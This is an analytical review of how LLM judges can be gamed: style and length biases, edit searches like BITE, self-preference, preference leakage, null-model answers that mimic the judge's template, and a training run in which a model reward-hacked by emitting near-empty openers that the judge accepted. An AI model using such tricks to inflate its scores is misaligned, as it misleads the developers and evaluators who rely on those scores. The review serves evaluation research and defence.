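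Some developers already train role-play systems on a judge's scores, which risks reward hacking. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write memory notes from the character's point of view. Another model, which didn't change during training, used the notes to write replies. GPT-5.1 graded how well these replies fitted the character, and its grades were part of the reward. GPT-5.1 also graded the finished system.

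Zhang and colleagues argue that this introduces no bias, citing comparisons with other judges and with people. But good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out bias. If GPT-5.1 overrated every reply from the trained system by half a point, its scores could still correlate well with people's across a mixed sample, even though part of the system's lead over its rivals would come from the overrating. A more informative test would compare the average gap between judge and human scores for the trained system with the gap for systems that never trained on the judge.

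There is some evidence of real improvement. The notes are meant to record what an event means to the character, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often the system retrieved the right interpretation. This measure doesn't depend on how convincing GPT-5.1 found the acting. The rate rose from 0.65 after ordinary training on examples to 0.73 after training on GPT-5.1's grades, while the best untrained system scored 0.41. The design also limits gaming, because the trained model writes only the notes and can't add a catchphrase directly to the reply.

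Using several judges is a common safeguard. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) also uses judges' scores for both training and evaluation. Its three judges had a kappa of 0.47 on 100 role-play instances, which the paper takes as a sign that no single judge dominates the reward. *PersonaArena* (2026) scores role-play with three judges and adds a fourth when they disagree too much. Both arrangements reduce the influence of one judge's peculiar tastes, but not of tastes the judges share. If all three like the same caricature, their scores will agree and *PersonaArena* will not add the fourth judge.

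## How much can style alone raise a score?

Judges share many preferences outside role-play too. Length, formatting, tone and resemblance to a judge's own writing can each raise an answer's score without improving its content. The effect is hard to measure because style and content usually change together. For example, an answer twice as long normally contains more information.

### Length

Dubois and colleagues measured how far length moves AlpacaEval by adding a sentence to the prompts of six models. One version asked for as much detail as possible, and another for the shortest answer that still gave the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, compared every answer with its own standard answers. The table gives the win rates of four models, in per cent, before and after the benchmark's correction for length:

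| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed answers instead of brief ones raised its uncorrected win rate by 41 points. Some of that gain was probably deserved, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a short one leaves out. Zheng and colleagues' padded lists isolate the effect of length better, because the padding added no information. As the judge, GPT-4 rarely rated the padded answers higher.

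Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's:

1. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's.
2. A logistic regression predicts these probabilities from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction.
3. The benchmark sets the length difference to zero, keeps the rest of the fitted regression and averages the new predictions.

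For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across instructions, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and the value never exceeds 1. The last term adjusts for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulties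 $\gamma_x$ once and fits the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change any other model's score.

Suppose a hypothetical model has $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.5$ and $\phi_{m,b} = 1$, ignoring the last term. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the regression predicts a win with probability $\sigma(-0.5 + 0.76)$, or 56%. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the prediction to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

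The correction cut the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 41 points to 10, but it didn't remove the effect for every model. After correction, Claude 2.1 was five points behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with standard prompts, but asking Claude for more detail closed the gap.

The ranking changed a lot. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 29th to ninth. Snorkel's tuned version of Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from second to tenth. Dubois and colleagues note that the models that lost the most places were open ones trained on preference feedback, which would make sense if those models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Their developers need not have intended this, because training on feedback with a similar bias would have had the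 same effect.

The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set won 3.7% of comparisons. But because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the difference to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual win rate.

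Ordinary instructions can also raise a score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 8B model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length, and that the best setting put it level with Mistral Medium.

### What style control leaves out

Arena's style control applies the same idea to people's votes. In the Bradley-Terry model that produces the ratings, it replaces the difference $\beta_A - \beta_B$ with

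$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \lambda_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$ (length, headings, bold phrases or list items), and $\lambda_k$ is that feature's estimated effect on votes. Arena ranks the models by $\beta$ alone, which compares them as if their answers had the same style.

Both corrections remove only the effects of features that someone measured. Neither regression has a term for cheerfulness, so if a model is always cheerful and judges like that, the advantage is included in $\theta_m$ or $\beta_A$ and counted as quality.

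Controlling for length can discard a real difference in quality, just as controlling for useful headings can. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects is better off with a complete list, which is longer than a partial one. If longer answers win because they are more complete, the regression will still assign part of that success to length. The votes or verdicts alone can't show how much of the length effect reflects better answers. Measuring that would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

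### Searching for edits that a judge rewards

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a program that searches for the style that a particular judge scores highest. It starts with a good answer, written by GPT-4.1-mini for pointwise scoring, and a menu of eight kinds of edit, such as adding emojis, adding bold text and headings, padding the answer, or making it more cheerful. In each round, a small helper model applies one edit, the judge scores the result, and the program uses the change in score to choose the next edit. After 25 rounds, it keeps the best-scoring answer. It needs no access to the judge beyond its scores.

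Yang and colleagues tested five judges, mostly models from 2025, namely o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They report a success rate above 65% and gains of 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. The 65% comes from the hardest setting, pairwise comparison on AlpacaEval's subjective questions. With pointwise scoring, at least 94% of answers gained a point or more.

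Much of this doesn't depend on learning what the judge likes. As with private testing on the Arena, keeping the highest of 25 noisy scores raises the result even if nothing about the answer improves. If a judge's scores for an unchanged answer varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 would be about a point too high on average. Yang and colleagues ran three simpler methods that help to separate the causes. One had a model rewrite the answer once for fluency and clarity. Another repeated this kind of rewrite for 25 rounds, and a third chose from BITE's menu of edits at random for 25 rounds. These are the average gains with pointwise scoring:

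| Questions | One rewrite | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, objective | 1.38 | 1.86 | 2.73 | 2.85 |
| AlpacaEval, subjective | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Arena-Hard, objective | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Arena-Hard, subjective | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

Several of these gains exceed the headline range of 1 to 2 points. The headline figures seem to average pointwise results with pairwise results, which use shorter scales. With Qwen3-235B as judge, for example, BITE gained 2.69 points in pointwise scoring and 1.42 in pairwise scoring, and the headline figure is 2.01.

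Learning which edits to use added only 0.04 to 0.12 points over choosing them at random, or 2% to 4% of BITE's total gain. BITE's answers did at least as well as those from random edits in 91% of direct comparisons, but that figure includes ties, and the average difference in score was 0.105. The set of available edits matters more, since random edits beat repeated rewriting by 0.5 to 0.9 points with the same number of attempts. A single rewrite with no selection accounts for about half the gain. Some of that may be real improvement, because rewriting can make an answer clearer and therefore better.

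The gains were larger on objective questions, where style ought to matter least. Yang and colleagues take this as proof that style can bias judgements of correctness. The larger gains could also arise because the judge's verdicts vary between calls when it can't determine whether an answer is right, and the search keeps the favourable ones.

Other results from the study don't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from luck. The final answers often failed to gain points from a different judge, which could be because judges score styles differently or because the original scores were lucky. When a model rewrote all the answers to strip out their style, BITE's advantage over the original answers on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4. This could be because the style was gone, or because lucky scores didn't recur when the judge scored the answers again. Scoring each finished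 answer several more times with the same judge would separate style from luck.

Some of the edits change more than style. One adds a citation to a book that doesn't exist, and another adds a claim that previous evaluators gave the answer high marks. GPT-5 rated how well each kind of edit preserved the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave padding 1.000 but the invented citations 0.717. An answer with an invented source is worse than the same answer without one, so giving it a higher score is a more serious error than giving a higher score for added emojis.

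BITE got past most of the defences that Yang and colleagues tried. A detector that caught every prompt-injection attack in the study flagged none of BITE's answers. They also adapted style control to subtract the part of a score that simple style features predict, but the average score of BITE's AlpacaEval answers barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.57. A more flexible version with 18 features did little better. Those features may not capture an answer's claim that other evaluators praised it, and no style feature can predict the part of a score that is due to luck. Switching at random between three paraphrases of the judge's prompt did help, cutting BITE's gain in one test from 3.11 to 1.77 points.

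### Which formats and tones help

Yang and colleagues used the answers from their searches to estimate which features each judge rewards. For each judge, they fitted a regression that predicts the change in score from the changes in 18 features, including length, list items, emojis, formality and how positive the wording is. Length and italics were associated with higher scores for all five judges. The judges differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave those answers lower scores.

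These estimates are less reliable than ones from testing one edit at a time. The search builds on its highest-scoring answers, so edits accumulate and later answers tend to be both longer and better scored. Length would therefore correlate with score even if the judge ignored it. Italics may have correlated with higher scores because the template for invented citations italicizes the book's title, and the judges rewarded the apparent source rather than the italics.

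The same problem affects tone. BITE's edits include a cheerful tone and appeals to authority, but none that only makes an answer sound more certain. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers could remove hedges such as "probably" and "it may be worth checking" from a set of answers, then have the judge score both versions several times. They would have to choose the answers carefully, because removing an accurate hedge makes an answer worse.

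### How an average bias near zero can leave room for gaming

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length is now a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as judges in both studies. Norman and colleagues report correlations of 0.0009 for Gemini and 0.0011 for Llama, yet BITE's main reported gains were 1.73 points with Gemini and 1.35 with Llama.

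The results are compatible because a correlation averages over answers, while a search keeps an edit only where it raises the score. Suppose an edit raises the score of 10% of answers by a point, lowers the score of another 10% by a point and does nothing to the rest. Its average effect is zero. Suppose there are eight such edits, each of which helps an independently chosen random 10% of answers. Someone who tries all eight on an answer, and keeps the original if none helps, gains a point on $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, of answers. A validation study that measured each edit's average effect would correctly find no bias.

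The studies also measured different things. Norman and colleagues looked only at length, and only at existing differences between answers from different models. BITE edited individual answers, and it can change format and tone as well as length.

The correlations may not capture everything about length, either. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02, so none of the 21 values differs reliably from zero. But MT-Bench's models range from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B. If the better models tended to write fuller answers, even an unbiased judge would have picked the longer answer more often than not, and the correlation should have been clearly above zero. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising beyond their single pairwise prompt.

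### Text that resembles the judge's own

Judges may also favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference, but other effects can look like it. When Dubois and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with three different judges, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also scored three other models an average of 6.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so about half of its apparent self-preference was general leniency towards models competing with the baseline. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

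*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate self-preference from leniency and quality. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose a set of 20, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen each set. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no judge could recognise its own phrasing.

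Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 rated its own sets 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge liked Kimi's sets. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{set}} + \varepsilon$$

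where $u$ absorbs how generous the judge is, $v$ how good the selecting model is, and $w$ how good the particular set is. What remains, $\beta_S$, is the extra score a judge gives to its own sets. It was 0.181 across all ten judges, and 0.003 after they removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same few scores.

Two judges that barely distinguish between sets could appear to favor their own. If other judges rated those two models' sets below average, the regression would predict low scores for them. A judge that gives every set nearly the same score would then score its own sets above the prediction, which would look like self-preference.

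When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the average effect was not significantly different from zero, but the standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being rated. Some judges may therefore favour their own choices by half a point while others mark them down. For a leaderboard with only one judge, that judge's effect matters more than the average.

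*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found clear self-preference when eight models ranked one another's written answers to medical questions, along with their own. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. Comparing judges on the same answer controls for quality. Leniency can't explain the result either, because every judge has to assign the same eight ranks. The size of the effect varied a lot from judge to judge.

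The two results are compatible. Only the medical answers carried traces of a model's prose, so a preference for familiar wording could show up only in the second study. The medical answers also contained opinions. A model that recommends a particular treatment will presumably also rank answers that recommend it higher, which biases the model toward its own answers for a reason unrelated to style.

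*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a way to tell self-preference from inability to judge. It takes questions that the judge itself got wrong and measures how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's answer. It then replaces the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the replacement 40% of the time, it can't tell which answers are wrong. If it picks the replacement only 30% of the time, the extra ten points are self-preference. Chae and colleagues cite an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that inability to judge accounts for almost 90% of measured self-preference.

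### Training on a relative's data

A model can also pick up a judge's style from its training data. Many developers train a smaller model, the student, to imitate example answers written by a stronger model. If that stronger model or a closely related one later serves as judge, the student may score well because it has learned habits that the judge rewards. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

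In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might have brought in another model's style. The three models that had written the answers then judged the trained models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

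The preference leakage score measures how far each judge favours its own student. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$,

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to $i$'s student, and $A_j$ is the same for $j$'s. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

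| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread. But every large score in the table involves Gemini, and one biased judge can produce a large score. Suppose GPT-4o rates the two students equally, while Gemini gives its own student 70%. GPT-4o's student then gets 50% from GPT-4o and 30% from Gemini, and Gemini's student gets 50% and 70%. The formula gives 21%, even though GPT-4o didn't favour its own student. All three rows would make sense if only Gemini favoured its student, or if GPT-4o and Llama had such similar styles that neither could favour its own student over the other's. Either way, using the same model as teacher and judge doesn't always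 produce a large bias.

Further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini support the idea that the bias comes through the training data. The bias grew with the share of the student's data that came from the related model, and was larger on subjective questions. It was largest for the smallest students, perhaps because they can copy a teacher's format more easily than its knowledge.

The main experiment's judges all date from 2024, so it doesn't show how strongly the latest judges favour their students. Newer work has found related favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that score models from their own family but never their own answers. It cites 2026 work by Pombal and colleagues that found such favouritism even when judges followed a rubric. Developers rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, so benchmark designers often can't tell whether a model they are testing is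 the judge's student.

### What the judge is told about the answer

Scores can also change when the answer stays the same. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges sets of story ingredients that the judges had earlier rated about equally. The researchers labelled each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and the others averaged 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Many benchmarks hide authorship from the judge, but an answer could still reveal it by mentioning which model wrote it.

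The judge's instructions can also state the consequences of its verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three open models to mark 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from harmless answers and refusals to openly harmful text. Each judge saw every response with a neutral system prompt, and again with short passages saying that a model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

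The judges became slightly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses marked unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the passage, across two sets of safety prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard. Their detailed results for the same datasets give smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the effect was on HarmBench.

The 9.8-point fall highlighted in the abstract comes from the passage about release to users, though the abstract mentions retraining and shutdown in the same sentence. The figure is for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and one kind of response, misleading answers to HarmBench's prompts. The share of these answers that the judge marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

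A judge weighing the consequences should have become stricter after reading that passage, since a mistake would expose millions of people to an unsafe model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made models avoid conflict when the stakes seem high. A simpler possibility is that the judges were reacting to the extra text. All three passages began by announcing important context about the evaluation, and the experiment had no comparison passage that did this without mentioning consequences. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of retraining, shutdown or release, so a judge's reasoning may not reveal that its instructions have shifted its verdicts.

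## How can an answer with no content score well?

BITE's searches start from a real answer, so part of the final score may reflect real quality. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead tested null models, programs that return the same text for every question, on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. One null model scored about as well as the best real models, or better, on all three, even though it should lose to any model that tries to answer.

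### A text that imitates the judge's prompt

Researchers first had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive texts. Some included statements that they were accurate, relevant and complete, and one was an instruction to the judge to choose it. These texts had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval, with a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as the judge.

The successful text imitated the structure of the judge's prompt. The judge receives the template and the pasted answers as one text, in which only headings and punctuation show where an answer ends. If an answer contains convincing headings of its own, the judge can end up comparing the wrong text. In the null-model study, it judged a fake comparison inside the answer instead of the real one. This worked whether the answer came first or second, so swapping the order didn't prevent it. Databases have long had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web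 form can run as a command if the software doesn't keep data and commands separate.

The table compares two versions of the null model with the best verified models on the leaderboards before October 2024. An automated search produced the second version by adding text in front of the first.

| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
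| Null model, after the search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The MT-Bench comparison is inexact because the null model's score covers only the first of the two turns. On AlpacaEval, an unverified entry had a slightly higher raw win rate (77.6%) than the null model. The length correction made the benchmark easier to fool. It added 17 points to the hand-written version's win rate because it treats a short answer that wins as one that would have won even more often at full length.

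Zheng, Pang and colleagues assumed that someone cheating couldn't see the test questions, so they ran their search on public questions from another dataset. But they knew the benchmarks' templates and could query the judge as they searched.

A judge can agree well with people and still give high scores to an answer with no content. On AlpacaEval's human-annotated examples, Llama 3 70B matched the majority preference 68.8% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4 (69.2%) and more often than individual people did (65.7%). With Llama 3 70B as judge, the null model hand-written for GPT-4 won only 0.2% of comparisons. After a search aimed at Llama 3 70B, a null model won 91.6%, while GPT-3.5, which answered the questions, won 19.7%. Neither an ordinary validation study nor a test that reused the GPT-4 text would have found much wrong with this judge. However, the search took 8,192 steps, compared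 with 384 for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

Hiding the template's exact wording didn't help much either. Zheng, Pang and colleagues ran their search on four paraphrases of AlpacaEval's template, with Llama 3 8B as judge, and then tried the result on the official template, where it still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%. A filter for unnatural text also failed to detect the hand-written version.

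Anyone who read two of a null model's answers would notice the cheating. But the same kind of text also works when it follows a real answer. With open models as judges, adding it to GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate above 90%. This would be a more practical way to cheat, since each answer would begin normally.

The GPT-4 judge is almost three years old, and apparently no one has published a rerun of the experiment with judges from 2025 or 2026. The scores show how badly these benchmarks could fail in 2024, but not how often a current judge would fail. Newer judges may recognise the trick, but they may also be more vulnerable to it if they follow instructions better. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suspect that the hand-written text failed on the Llama judges because those models were worse at following instructions. Routine testing by developers would make the question easier to settle, but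 *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes that developers rarely test their judges systematically or report the results alongside benchmark scores.

Some judge prompts now include precautions. One in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) places the answer between two markers, with instructions to treat everything between them as the answer and to treat text crafted for a high score as very poor. Both measures seem sensible, but the markers are ordinary text, so an answer could include copies of them unless the software removes those first.

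### Short phrases that raise any score

A cheat may not need to imitate the template if the judge grades one answer at a time. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for four-word phrases that would raise the score of any text they followed. They developed the phrases on FlanT5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 40 summaries from SummEval and 24 replies from TopicalChat, a set of human-rated chatbot replies. They then added them to other texts from the same datasets.

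With pointwise scoring on a scale from 1 to 5, the average grade for overall quality rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chatbot replies. Pairwise comparison was much less vulnerable. Phrases developed specifically for it raised the average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina, Liusie and Gales suggest that comparisons are harder to manipulate because a phrase has to work whatever the other text is.

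Pairwise comparison still isn't safe in general, since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use it and null models scored well on both. The four-word phrases were meant to sway the judge's comparison of the two answers, whereas the null model's text replaced that comparison with a different one, so the judge never properly weighed the rival answer.

FlanT5-XL was also a poor judge to begin with. Its pointwise grades for the overall quality of summaries had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings. Raina, Liusie and Gales also tried the pointwise phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases worked well on all three when the judges graded how naturally a chatbot reply continued the conversation, but less well when the stronger judges graded overall quality. No serious benchmark would use any of these judges today, so the study is better evidence about the two formats than about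 current error rates.

### Empty answers marked correct

A judge can accept an answer with no content even when it has a known solution to check against. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote little more than "Thought process:". Their judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

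They then tested twelve judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution", some of them in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The judge was given a question, the reference answer and the response, and had to output yes or no depending on whether the response matched the reference. Every yes was therefore a mistake, and the standard prompt included an instruction to output no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The questions came from five datasets, three of them in mathematics.

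The table shows how often, in per cent, nine of the judges made this mistake. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset. For comparison, the first column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of how well judges check answers against references.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
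|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.70 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.00 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.15 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.30 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.50 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.05 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.95 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 95.00 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM (7B) | 94.45 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The averages also understate the risk, since someone gaming a judge would use whichever response worked best on it. o1, the best of the general-purpose judges, accepted one opener on 37.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems.

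A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of false acceptances was low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter version had the lowest rate, but only because it was a bad judge, with a kappa of 0.10 against human verdicts. A low rate is useful only if the judge also accepts correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, gives the example of AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

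Blocking the ten known responses wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for phrases with similar meanings and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked one slightly reworded opener as a correct answer to 50.0% of GSM8K questions.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. A first sentence typically just introduces the solution. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted only 0.1% of empty answers, and its kappa with human verdicts was 0.90.

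Most of the average improvement came without the fragments. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge, started from the same Qwen model and was trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted 1.1% of empty answers, down from 12.6% for the original model. Some of that drop may have come from the prompt, because both trained judges used a different template from the original model. The fragments mattered more in the worst case, where adding them cut the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

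Master-RM's near-zero rate applies to responses that resemble its training examples. None of the ten responses tested was in the training set, but six were openers, which the judge had learned to reject from the fragments in its training data. Zhao and colleagues searched for new responses that might fool GPT-4o, but they didn't do this for Master-RM.

*Checking the Checkers* describes later work in which searching for strings that fool a judge made a large difference. Researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings and got error rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time. It also reports that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up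 to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers, which output a score directly, remained robust.

### What makes a judge harder to fool

A reference answer seems to help more when the response has some content to compare with it. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answer 3,565 questions from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, without seeing the options. The models answered normally, and then again under instructions meant to game the judge. In one version, they had to give long answers. In another, they had to stay vague and mention several possibilities when unsure. In a third, they were given the correct answer and had to state it first and contradict it later. Four judges then compared every response with the reference answer.

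Khatore and colleagues report that all three tactics lowered the average score, except when Gemma 2 2B judged GPQA Diamond. That small model accepted far more answers than the other judges, including every answer in some subsets, so a reference answer doesn't help a judge that can't compare other answers with it. The result for contradictory answers is encouraging. Every one was supposed to contain the correct answer, so the judges evidently based their scores on more than the first line.

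The results for hedging are more mixed than this summary suggests. When the judges could give partial credit on GPQA Diamond, hedging slightly raised Qwen's average score in seven of eight comparisons. Each comparison had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain increases this small. The study better supports the claim that hedging gains little than the claim that it always lowers scores.

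Some of the hedged answers also deserved their lower scores. One question asked how the spectrum of a lithium ion compares with that of hydrogen. The normal answer correctly said that the wavelengths are one-ninth as long, while the hedged one said only that they are shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number.

These attacks were also fairly weak. The researchers wrote the gaming instructions in advance, didn't adapt them to the judges' scores, and didn't test empty responses. Judges with similar information could reject an evasive answer yet accept a colon, perhaps because the evasive answer visibly differs from the reference and the colon contains nothing to compare with it.

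Binary verdicts may be no harder to game than partial credit, though Khatore and colleagues conclude that they are. On GPQA Diamond, hedging turned a failure into a pass on 0% to 9% of questions, depending on the judge and the model, but it raised the partial-credit score on 13% to 49%. These rates aren't comparable, because a rise of 0.1 counted as a success under partial credit, and they leave out questions where hedging lowered the score. Dividing each change in average score by the spread of the scores gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, hedging lowered scores by an average of 0.14 standard deviations in both formats, across all 16 combinations of judge, model and question type. A binary verdict prevents small undeserved gains, but it gives an empty answer full marks if the judge wrongly passes it.

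The evidence for narrowing the judge's question is stronger. Zhao and colleagues removed the original problem from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. These are the shares of empty answers that Qwen2.5 72B accepted:

| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
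| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judge models solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. If the judge's solution is right, the two match and even a blank response passes. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally, and the drop on mathematics fits the idea. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o1, which was built to reason through hard problems, accepted only 0.4% of empty answers on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

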